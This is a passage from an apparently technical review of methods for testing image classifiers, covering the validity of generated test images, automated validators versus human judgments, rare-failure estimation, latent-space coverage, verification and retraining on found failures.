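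Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests for every combination of eight networks, three tools and four coverage measures. In 72% of these 96 comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. This figure overstates the problem because DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so the invalid tests were bound to cover at least as much in all 32 of its comparisons. For the other two tools, the share was about 59%.

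They also added the VAE's probability to the objective that *DeepXplore* maximises, so that the search would favour images similar to the training data. On MNIST, this produced more than five times as many valid tests from the same seeds. Across both datasets, the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE guided the search and classified the resulting tests as valid or invalid. A search that maximises a validator's score can also find images that the validator wrongly accepts, so an independent check would have provided stronger evidence.

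### Why the validator needs testing

A density model estimates how probable an image is, and it can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Suppose a crude model of CIFAR-10 treats each of an image's 3,072 colour values as an independent normal variable with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60. Apart from a constant, the log of an image's probability density is

−½ Σ ((v − 120) / 60)², summed over the colour values v.

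For a typical training photograph, this comes to about −1,536. For a low-contrast picture of a house number, whose pixel values typically differ from 120 by only 30, it comes to −384. The model therefore assigns a far higher probability to the house number than to the photographs it was trained on, and it would assign the highest probability to a plain grey square.

Generative models can assign high density to images unlike their training data. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can do this with SVHN images. They chose MNIST and SVHN as training sets because models trained on these do not have this problem, so the error rates they report may be too low for other data.

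The choice of out-of-distribution examples matters too. A validator that separates digits from images of trousers may still accept a misshapen digit, which a tester is much more likely to encounter.

The result also depends on which generative model the validator uses. With a VAE, the validator rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST images for any classifier. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, the validator rejected all of them. At least one of the two validators must have been wrong about many of these images, and people would have to judge the images to determine which.

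### What people saw in the output of five tools

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge images from five tools. The tools were DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus, DeepXplore (adapted to test one network at a time) and Feature Perturbations (Dunn and colleagues' method, which adjusts a GAN's internal values).

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from the class "5". Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, all from the class "pizza". The researchers left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no suitable way to describe such photographs with curves. Two people each chose a class for every image or marked it as outside the domain. The study excluded images on which they disagreed about validity.

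The last column of the table multiplies the two rates to estimate the share of images that could count as real failures.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid | Valid images that kept the label | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *DeepXplore* | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
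| SVHN | *DeepXplore* | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| | SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | *DeepXplore* | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| | SINVAD | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*DeepXplore*'s lighting rule sometimes produced invalid images by turning the whole picture almost white or black. SINVAD produced convincing house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5. On ImageNet, with a GAN instead of its usual VAE, SINVAD produced some incoherent patchworks. The researchers who ran this test suggest that SINVAD did worse than Feature Perturbations there because it does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

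DeepJanus did well on MNIST, where curves describe the digits accurately. On SVHN it turned colour photographs into black and white outlines, which people often found unreadable or read as a different digit.

These rates cover only images the network misclassified, from one class per dataset. The ImageNet figures are especially uncertain, since people agreed on the validity of only ten of SINVAD's 20 images. On SVHN, the two assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of each tool's images. The table excludes these images, although they include some of the most ambiguous.

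### Agreement between validators and people

Riccio and Tonella ran two automated validators, the VAE method of Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, on the same images. SelfOracle also uses a VAE but needs no examples of invalid images. It measures the VAE's reconstruction error on each training image, fits a statistical distribution to these errors, and sets a threshold that the errors of only a chosen share of familiar images (0.01% in this study) should exceed.

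On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. The counts behind this figure are less encouraging:

| Dataset | Images people found invalid | Rejected by Dola's method | Rejected by SelfOracle | Images people found valid | Rejected by Dola's method | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
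| SVHN | 70 | 40 | 29 | 296 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that accepted every image would have matched people's judgments about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. On MNIST, both validators accepted every invalid image and rejected many valid ones. On SVHN, most of the invalid images they rejected came from DeepJanus, whose black and white outlines were unlike the training photographs. The validators also rejected nearly all the DeepJanus images that people could read.

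The errors arise because the validators compare low-level image features with the training data, while people look for a recognisable object. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so faint noise makes an image differ from the VAE's training data but leaves the digit easy to read. Dola and colleagues' method rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits, all of which people recognised. Its 42% rejection rate in the earlier experiment is therefore better interpreted as the share of images that differed from the training data than as the share that were unrecognisable.

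ImageNet causes the opposite problem, because its photographs contain so many textures and edges that the VAE can reconstruct almost anything made of them, including an incoherent patchwork. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on slightly noisy images and adding human input about what the images mean. Neither validator checks whether the label is still correct, so both could accept a clear 6 that was made from a 5 and is still labelled 5.

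### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The tools in that study differed in their search methods as well as their generators. Maryam and colleagues therefore used the same genetic algorithm with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They tested classifiers on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. The GAN for ImageNet was BigGAN, and the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned for each task.

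Each generator supplied 100 starting images for every task. The search used only the images that the classifier labeled correctly. It ran twice, once with small mutations and once with mutations that started ten times larger. Two people judged each misclassified image, with 364 people taking part. The table gives the number of images that people found valid and that had kept their label.

| Task | VAE, small / large mutations | GAN, small / large mutations | Diffusion model, small / large mutations |
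|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| SVHN | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

The VAE and the GAN were better suited to simple digits, at least with large mutations, and the diffusion model was clearly better for photographs. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the paper's counts of 37 and 5 give a factor of about seven.

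The VAE's low counts on photographs are partly due to a shortage of seeds, because the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas. With small mutations, 21 of those 25 pizzas led to a usable failure.

Large mutations found failures faster, and Maryam and colleagues saw no clear evidence that these mutations generally made images less valid or less likely to keep their label. The diffusion model on SVHN was an exception, with usable failures falling from 15 to 4. The researchers kept every latent value within the range observed for the generator, and their preliminary experiments suggested that this limit was essential for validity.

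The diffusion model took 1 to 2 seconds per image, while the VAE and the GAN took 0.3 to 21 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10 with large mutations, a typical diffusion search took roughly 11 minutes to generate about 350 images, while a GAN search took about a second. After accounting for the images that people rejected, finding each usable failure took about 26 minutes of image generation with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN.

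However, people had to check about 14 GAN images to find each usable failure, compared with two or three images from the diffusion model. If checking costs more than computing, the diffusion model may be cheaper overall, even though it is slower.

The ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train and the VAE 42 hours. Fine-tuning the diffusion model took only half an hour, because it started from an existing model and covered just two classes.

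### Validators and human checks since 2025

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, some based on pixels and others on features computed by trained networks. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of scores indicate a valid change. When its confidence is too low, a person labels some of the remaining images and the classifier trains again.

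In one study, a diffusion model added rain, fog or snow to photographs of power equipment in South Korea. Two trained labellers looked for distorted or invented content. Experts from the company that supplied the photographs then checked whether each defect, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and whether any new one had appeared. Because the network's task is to find defects, this second check tested whether the images kept their labels. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 images in the final dataset passed both checks.

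The validator reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images. That figure includes the images people labelled, and accuracy on the rest was about 95%. On a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% for the validator to reach 96%, and accuracy on the rest was about 92%. Ghobari and colleagues also found their method more accurate than validators that rely on a single measure, including a VAE's reconstruction error. Part of its advantage over the older validators is therefore that people teach it which changes are valid for the task.

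Automatic screening can still pass many images that people reject. Merabishvili and colleagues showed assessors only generated images that met limits on similarity and on the classifier's confidence, yet the assessors rejected more than half of the MNIST images made without truncation.

*DILLEMA* (2025), which alters test images with language models and a diffusion model, reports much better results. People found that only one of 300 randomly chosen images had lost its label. They also checked 100 images that the classifier got wrong, and could still recognise most of them. The second check is more useful to a tester because failures are more likely than other images to have lost their label. In driving scenes, the altered images preserved the road in 98.9% of the cases on which people agreed, but pedestrians in only 84.6% (11 of 13).

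A picture can be valid and correctly labelled and still cause a failure only because a computer rendered it. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) checks for this by recreating 53 rendered scenes inside a real vehicle, with three participants and objects such as a phone and a baby seat. For 89% of the features compared, the system was either right on both the rendered and the real image or wrong on both. This is good evidence for the renderings overall, but the figure combines shared successes with shared failures, so it does not give the share of failures that would also occur in a real car.

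### The dispute over ambiguous inputs

Researchers disagree about how far a test should move from its seed. Merabishvili and colleagues distinguish robustness testing, which changes an image without changing its meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for new valid images. They include boundary testing, which searches for images where two classes have similar scores, in generalisation testing. Human ratings of images from SINVAD and Mimicry showed that people often find such boundary images ambiguous too.

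One argument for small changes is that they provide a clear oracle. If a barely altered 5 is still obviously a 5, the tester can count any other answer as an error without relabelling the image. DLFuzz kept the label in 99% of its valid MNIST images and 95% of its valid ImageNet images. The main objection is that such tests reveal little new, because they stay close to images the tester already has.

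Boundary tests reach images that an ordinary test set rarely contains. They show where a network switches from one class to another, and a developer can compare that point with where people switch. They can also expose a badly placed boundary before it causes errors on the test set, as SINVAD's class escape rate did when Kang and colleagues mixed up a few training labels.

Ambiguous images are hard to use as tests because neither answer is clearly wrong when people are split between two classes. This problem grows as networks improve, because a good network's decision boundary tends to lie where people are also unsure. A search that stops as soon as the prediction changes will then return mostly ambiguous images, and counting them all as errors would make a good network look worse than it is.

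Testers can still use ambiguous images to judge some of a network's answers if enough people label them. Suppose 12 of 20 people read a digit as a 4 and 8 read it as a 9. A network that answers "2" is wrong, because nobody saw a 2, but a tester should not count "9" as an error. A network that gives "4" a score of 0.99 may be overconfident, since only 12 of the 20 people chose 4. Two assessors per image are too few for this kind of test, and studies that discard disagreements lose the data required for it.

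An image can be far from its seed and still be clear, so the choice is also less strict than the dispute suggests. People judged all 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations valid and correctly labelled. With large mutations, 63 of the 73 misclassified pizza images from the diffusion model also met both conditions. Such images are clear and contain new content, so they are the best evidence of ordinary errors, but someone has to confirm their labels.

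Chen's tool, Detect, calls a feature relevant if changing it can change the correct answer. For a network that detects glasses, the presence of glasses is relevant, while eyebrows and sunlight are not. If an irrelevant feature changes, the network's raw score for the class should stay nearly the same, and Detect counts a large shift as a robustness failure. If a relevant feature changes, Detect searches for the decision boundary, and a vision-language model gives the new image its own label.

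This avoids applying the seed's label to an image it no longer fits. However, the vision-language model both determines which features are relevant and supplies the new labels, so its mistakes can create false failures. The generator also cannot always change one feature alone. Removing glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows, and Detect then treats the whole change as relevant. A tester would need people to check a sample of both the relevance decisions and the new labels.

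## What a set of found failures establishes

If people have checked every failure a search found and agree that the network is wrong about each image, then each image proves that the network can fail. The number of failures is weak evidence of how often the network will fail in use, because a search concentrates on the regions where failures are common.

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, tested a classifier of German traffic signs on images generated by a conditional VAE. The failure rate on these images depended on where in the latent space they looked. It was 7.8% with random latent values between −1 and 1, 33% with values between −2 and 2, and as much as 97% when they added a gradient search. On real test photographs, the same classifier is wrong 10.9% of the time.

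### From a count to a rate

Imagine testing a pedestrian detector on 1,000 street photographs with simulated fog. The search soon settles on dense fog, so 900 of the images show dense fog and 100 show clearer conditions. The detector fails on 300 images, all of them in dense fog. If only one image in 1,000 shows dense fog in use, and the detector fails on a third of those, its failure rate is

0.001 × 300/900 ≈ 0.00033,

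or one image in 3,000, although 30% of the tests failed.

Importance sampling makes this correction for each image separately. If p(x) is the probability of an input in use and q(x) is the probability with which the tester picks it, then for N tests

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the inputs that fail.

A dense-fog image has a weight of 0.001/0.9 ≈ 0.0011, so the 300 failures again give 0.00033. An image in clearer conditions has a weight of 0.999/0.1 ≈ 10. A single failure among those 100 images would add 0.01 to the estimate, making it about thirty times higher. Even if none of them fails, 100 images are too few to rule out a 3% failure rate in clearer conditions. The weights remove the bias, but showing that the overall rate is low still takes many tests in ordinary conditions.

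The tester also has to know q. A genetic algorithm makes this nearly impossible, because each candidate depends on earlier results. The algorithm will also select more of the dense-fog photographs that are closest to failure, so even the one-third figure would be too high. It is safer to use the search only to find the bad region, then calculate the rate from a fresh random sample that includes extra images from that region.

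Knowing p is often harder. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph. The weights also become unstable when many numbers vary. If each of 784 pixels contributes a factor of 1.1, the image's weight is 1.1^784 ≈ 10^32, and a few images with such large weights determine the whole estimate. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when only a few named parameters vary.

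### Estimating very rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid importance weights by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. They score each input by s(x), the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the network fails when s(x) is zero or more. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, works as follows:

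1. It draws a large number of inputs from a chosen distribution, such as 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph.
2. It keeps the tenth with the highest s and records the lowest value among them as the first level.
3. It copies the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level or leaves the distribution's range.
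4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then measures the share of inputs that fail.

If the method keeps a tenth of the inputs at each of six steps and 30% of the last group fail, the failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. Random sampling would need more than three million draws on average to find one failure. Hill climbing also moves towards failures, but it does not track what share of the inputs it has moved into.

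Webb and colleagues first tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. The method found violations of all 172 properties that the network could violate and none of the other 328. Ten billion random draws missed eight of the 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, the method also agreed with random sampling wherever failures were common enough for random sampling to find them.

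The result is only as relevant as the distribution in step 1. In the image experiments, every pixel could change independently by up to a fixed amount, which is unlike the changes a camera produces. A tester could use a distribution of fog densities or camera angles instead. The method also needs scores that rise as inputs get closer to a failure, so it would have trouble finding the "not a number" fault that Odena and Goodfellow planted.

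A result of zero means only that the estimated failure rate fell below a chosen limit. In one experiment that limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, but even a rate below this doesn't prove that the network is safe. In 784 dimensions, a box with sides 70% as long as those of the permitted region fills only about 10⁻¹²¹ of it, so the network could fail everywhere in that box and still get a result of zero. This hardly matters if the noise is random, but an attacker could choose inputs inside the box. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary.

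### Covering combinations in a latent space

A tester may also want to know whether the tests have left whole kinds of image untried. Ten settings for each of seven transformations give ten million combinations, but combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only two or three settings to coincide, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. Combinatorial testing therefore uses a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any t transformations appears at least once. In this example, 121 tests are enough to cover every pair of settings from different transformations.

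Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, apply the idea to the latent space of a VAE:

1. They divide each latent number's range into 20 intervals that are equally probable under the prior.
2. They choose a region by the length of the latent vectors, for example the one that contains the middle 99% of draws from the prior.
3. They build a covering array in which each row gives one interval for every latent number. For any three latent numbers, every combination of intervals that can occur in the region appears in some row.
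4. They pick a latent vector within each row's intervals, adjust it if it lies outside the region, and decode it.

The MNIST model uses nine latent numbers, each divided into 20 intervals, so there are 20⁹, or about 500 billion, combinations of intervals. Any three of the numbers have 8,000 combinations, and there are 84 ways to choose the three, which gives 672,000 three-way combinations. Each image covers 84 of them. A set of 14,658 images was enough to cover every three-way combination that can occur in the common region, while random sampling needed about 100,000 images.

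CIT4DNN is most useful for rare inputs. One region it tests contains about one random draw in 10,000, with vectors much longer or much shorter than usual. On MNIST, CIT4DNN covered this region with 16,073 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and covered only 88% of the combinations.

The images have no labels, so a failure here means two networks disagree. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) gives the counts used to calculate the share of disagreements in the table.

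| Dataset | Common region (99% of draws) | Rarest region (0.01% of draws) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity driving images | 6.0% | 6.0% |

For MNIST, a region between these two contains about 1% of draws, and the two networks disagreed on 11.3% of the tests from it. The disagreement rate across all the MNIST tests is 12.3%, but it falls to about 5.3% when each region is weighted by its probability. The rarest region contributes 0.002 percentage points of that. Even 5.3% is too high for real digits, because the networks' accuracies on the MNIST test set are 99.05% and 98.53%, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of it.

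Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. The generator may explain part of this. If the latent vectors of the 60,000 training digits follow the prior, only about six of them lie in the rarest region, so the decoder was trained on almost no examples from there. The researchers inspected samples by eye and used automatic measures of realism, but these checks do not establish whether the images that produced the disagreements show clear digits.

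According to the paper, CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many faults as SINVAD and ran 90 times faster. The thesis reports more mixed results. On MNIST's common region, SINVAD found 842 faults in five hours. CIT4DNN found 671 in its first run, and a version with twice as many tests found 1,339 in under a minute. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs instead of a network's weak points, which may not be the same.

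The main weakness is that an interval of a latent number may not mean anything to a person. A tester who covers every combination of brightness, blur and angle can say what they have tested, but changing one latent number may alter a digit's slant and thickness together, or alter the digit in a way no one can name. Dola reports that the latent numbers of her Fashion-MNIST models did not correspond to recognisable features. There is some indirect evidence that the intervals still produce variety, since a combined set of common and rare digits filled more of DeepHyperion's feature maps than a later version of that tool did.

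Full coverage also leaves most combinations of intervals for any four latent numbers untested, because there are 160,000 of them and 14,658 images can include at most 9%. Like neuron coverage, the measure can also be raised with unusable images, since it counts the combinations they include.

### Grouping failures into causes

A thousand failures may all have the same cause, or each may have a different one. Speth and colleagues group failures by their latent vectors, assuming that images with similar vectors share visible features such as brightness. To find the failures, they draw a random latent vector, then use projected gradient descent to change each number in it by up to 0.5 in the direction that makes the classifier perform worse. The table compares the share of failures from this method with the share from random vectors alone.

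| Classifier | Random vectors | Gradient search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary convolutional network | 0.21% | 14.7% | 70 times |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% | 75 times |
| Traffic signs, ordinary convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% | 10 times |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer network | 1.7% | 44.2% | 25 times |

The search helps most where random sampling rarely finds failures. Both methods rank the two networks for each dataset in the same order, so counts from the same search can be useful for comparing networks even though they are not failure rates. The counts are less reliable for comparing classes. The search made the sign classifier fail on 99.9% of "bicycles crossing" signs but only 2.6% of "no entry" signs. "No entry" has a distinctive design, but it also has four times as many training images. The VAE learned from the same images, so the bicycle signs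 it generates may be worse pictures.

The next step uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups closely packed points and leaves out isolated ones. Each group is a possible fault. Decoding the average of its vectors gives the tester a typical image to inspect.

To check this, Speth and colleagues planted a fault by mislabeling training images with bright borders, which made up 10% of the training set. For the "no passing" sign, they found a group of 385 failures at a distance of 0.41 from the average latent vector of bright-bordered images, while the three groups from the original classifier were all more than 1.09 away. The typical image of the new group also had a bright border.

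This was a favourable test. The researchers chose brightness because they had already seen brightness groups in the original classifier's failures and knew that the VAE represented it, and they knew what to look for. In an experiment with 30% wrong labels, about half of the randomly generated "no passing" signs had bright borders, and the search raised this share only to about 60%. A shared feature among failures is therefore weak evidence of a cause unless the tester also knows how common it is among images that pass.

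A group of failures is best treated as a hypothesis about which feature causes them. The tester can check it by changing only that feature and seeing whether the network's prediction changes, as Leclerc and colleagues did by replacing the coffee in a rendered mug. Groups also cannot reveal a fault that appears only in images the generator cannot produce. Speth and colleagues had to abandon CIFAR-100 because their VAE produced only blurred images.

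### Proofs over a range of settings

Verification calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole range of settings at once, so it also covers the settings between those a search tries.

Suppose a tiny network computes two numbers from an image brightened by β, a = 0.5 + 2β and b = 0.2 + 2β, and is right as long as a is greater than b. For β from 0 to 0.2, a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and b lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A verifier that uses only these ranges can't prove that the network is right, because they allow a − b to be as low as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, even though the true difference is always 0.3. The verifier can split the range of β in half. For β from 0 to 0.1, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.4. For β from 0.1 to 0.2, a is at least 0.7 and b is at most 0.6. The difference is at least 0.1 in both halves, which proves that the network is right at every brightness in the range.

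A real verifier repeats this calculation for every layer, and the limits usually become looser from layer to layer. Splitting the range makes them tighter but takes more computation. With three parameters, splitting each range into a hundred pieces requires a million separate proofs.

Rotation is harder to verify than brightness because each pixel takes its value from a different part of the picture as the angle changes. In a 30-degree rotation, a pixel ten pixels from the centre sweeps along an arc about five pixels long. If the arc crosses the edge of a pen stroke, the pixel's value can range from black to white. Treating every such pixel separately allows images that are not rotations of the digit. The verifier therefore has to use narrow ranges of angles or keep track of how the pixels change together.

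A successful proof covers one seed image, one range of settings and one formula, including its rules for interpolation and for filling empty corners, so it doesn't extend to other photographs or to a real camera that tilts and blurs at the same time. Verification and search are most informative together. If a search finds failures on 30 of 100 test images and a verifier certifies 55 others, between 55 and 70 of the images are safe over the range, and the status of 15 is unknown.

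Exact verification is NP-hard, so its running time probably grows quickly with the size of the network. In 2018, Webb and colleagues wrote that exact methods did not scale to common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. Approximate methods could handle larger networks but could not certify every safe image. One ran out of graphics memory on a small MNIST network when each pixel could change by 0.2. These limits apply to the tools of that time, but the problem is still hard.

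Randomised smoothing takes a different approach and certifies a vote instead of the network itself. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a share P of all possible noisy copies, greater than one half, would get that answer, the vote cannot change for any image within a distance of

σΦ⁻¹(P)

of the original. This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary in random noise, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. With σ = 0.25 and P = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58.

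P is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the certified distance at 99.9% confidence is 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises it only to 0.95. The one-pixel shift of a 4 in the earlier example has a length of about 7.1 on the same scale, so a certificate against faint noise does not cover even that harmless change.

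### Retraining on the failures

Developers often add the failures to the training data. The network then usually does better on similar images, but improvement on new ones is less certain. The AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues retrained still failed on most poses of unfamiliar objects, and Nguyen and colleagues could still fool LeNet after fifteen rounds of retraining.

The evidence from ordinary and real images is mixed. Training on *DeepXplore*'s images or synthetic fog brought small gains, but training with noise made Ford and colleagues' network much worse on low-contrast images. Training on proven limits can also have side effects. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network as it learned to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It also became more resistant to changes of 0.2, but its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data.

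Another risk is that an input found as a failure may no longer match its label. Speth and colleagues deliberately introduced systematic labelling errors into a sign classifier's training images. Its test accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.8% when 2% of the images were mislabelled, and to 80.8% when 10% were.

A developer should therefore keep some groups of failures out of the retraining data and test the retrained network on them, on the ordinary test set, and on real photographs of the same condition. Retraining moves the failure boundary, so the developer also needs to repeat the search with the same budget to see whether failures have become harder to find or have only moved.
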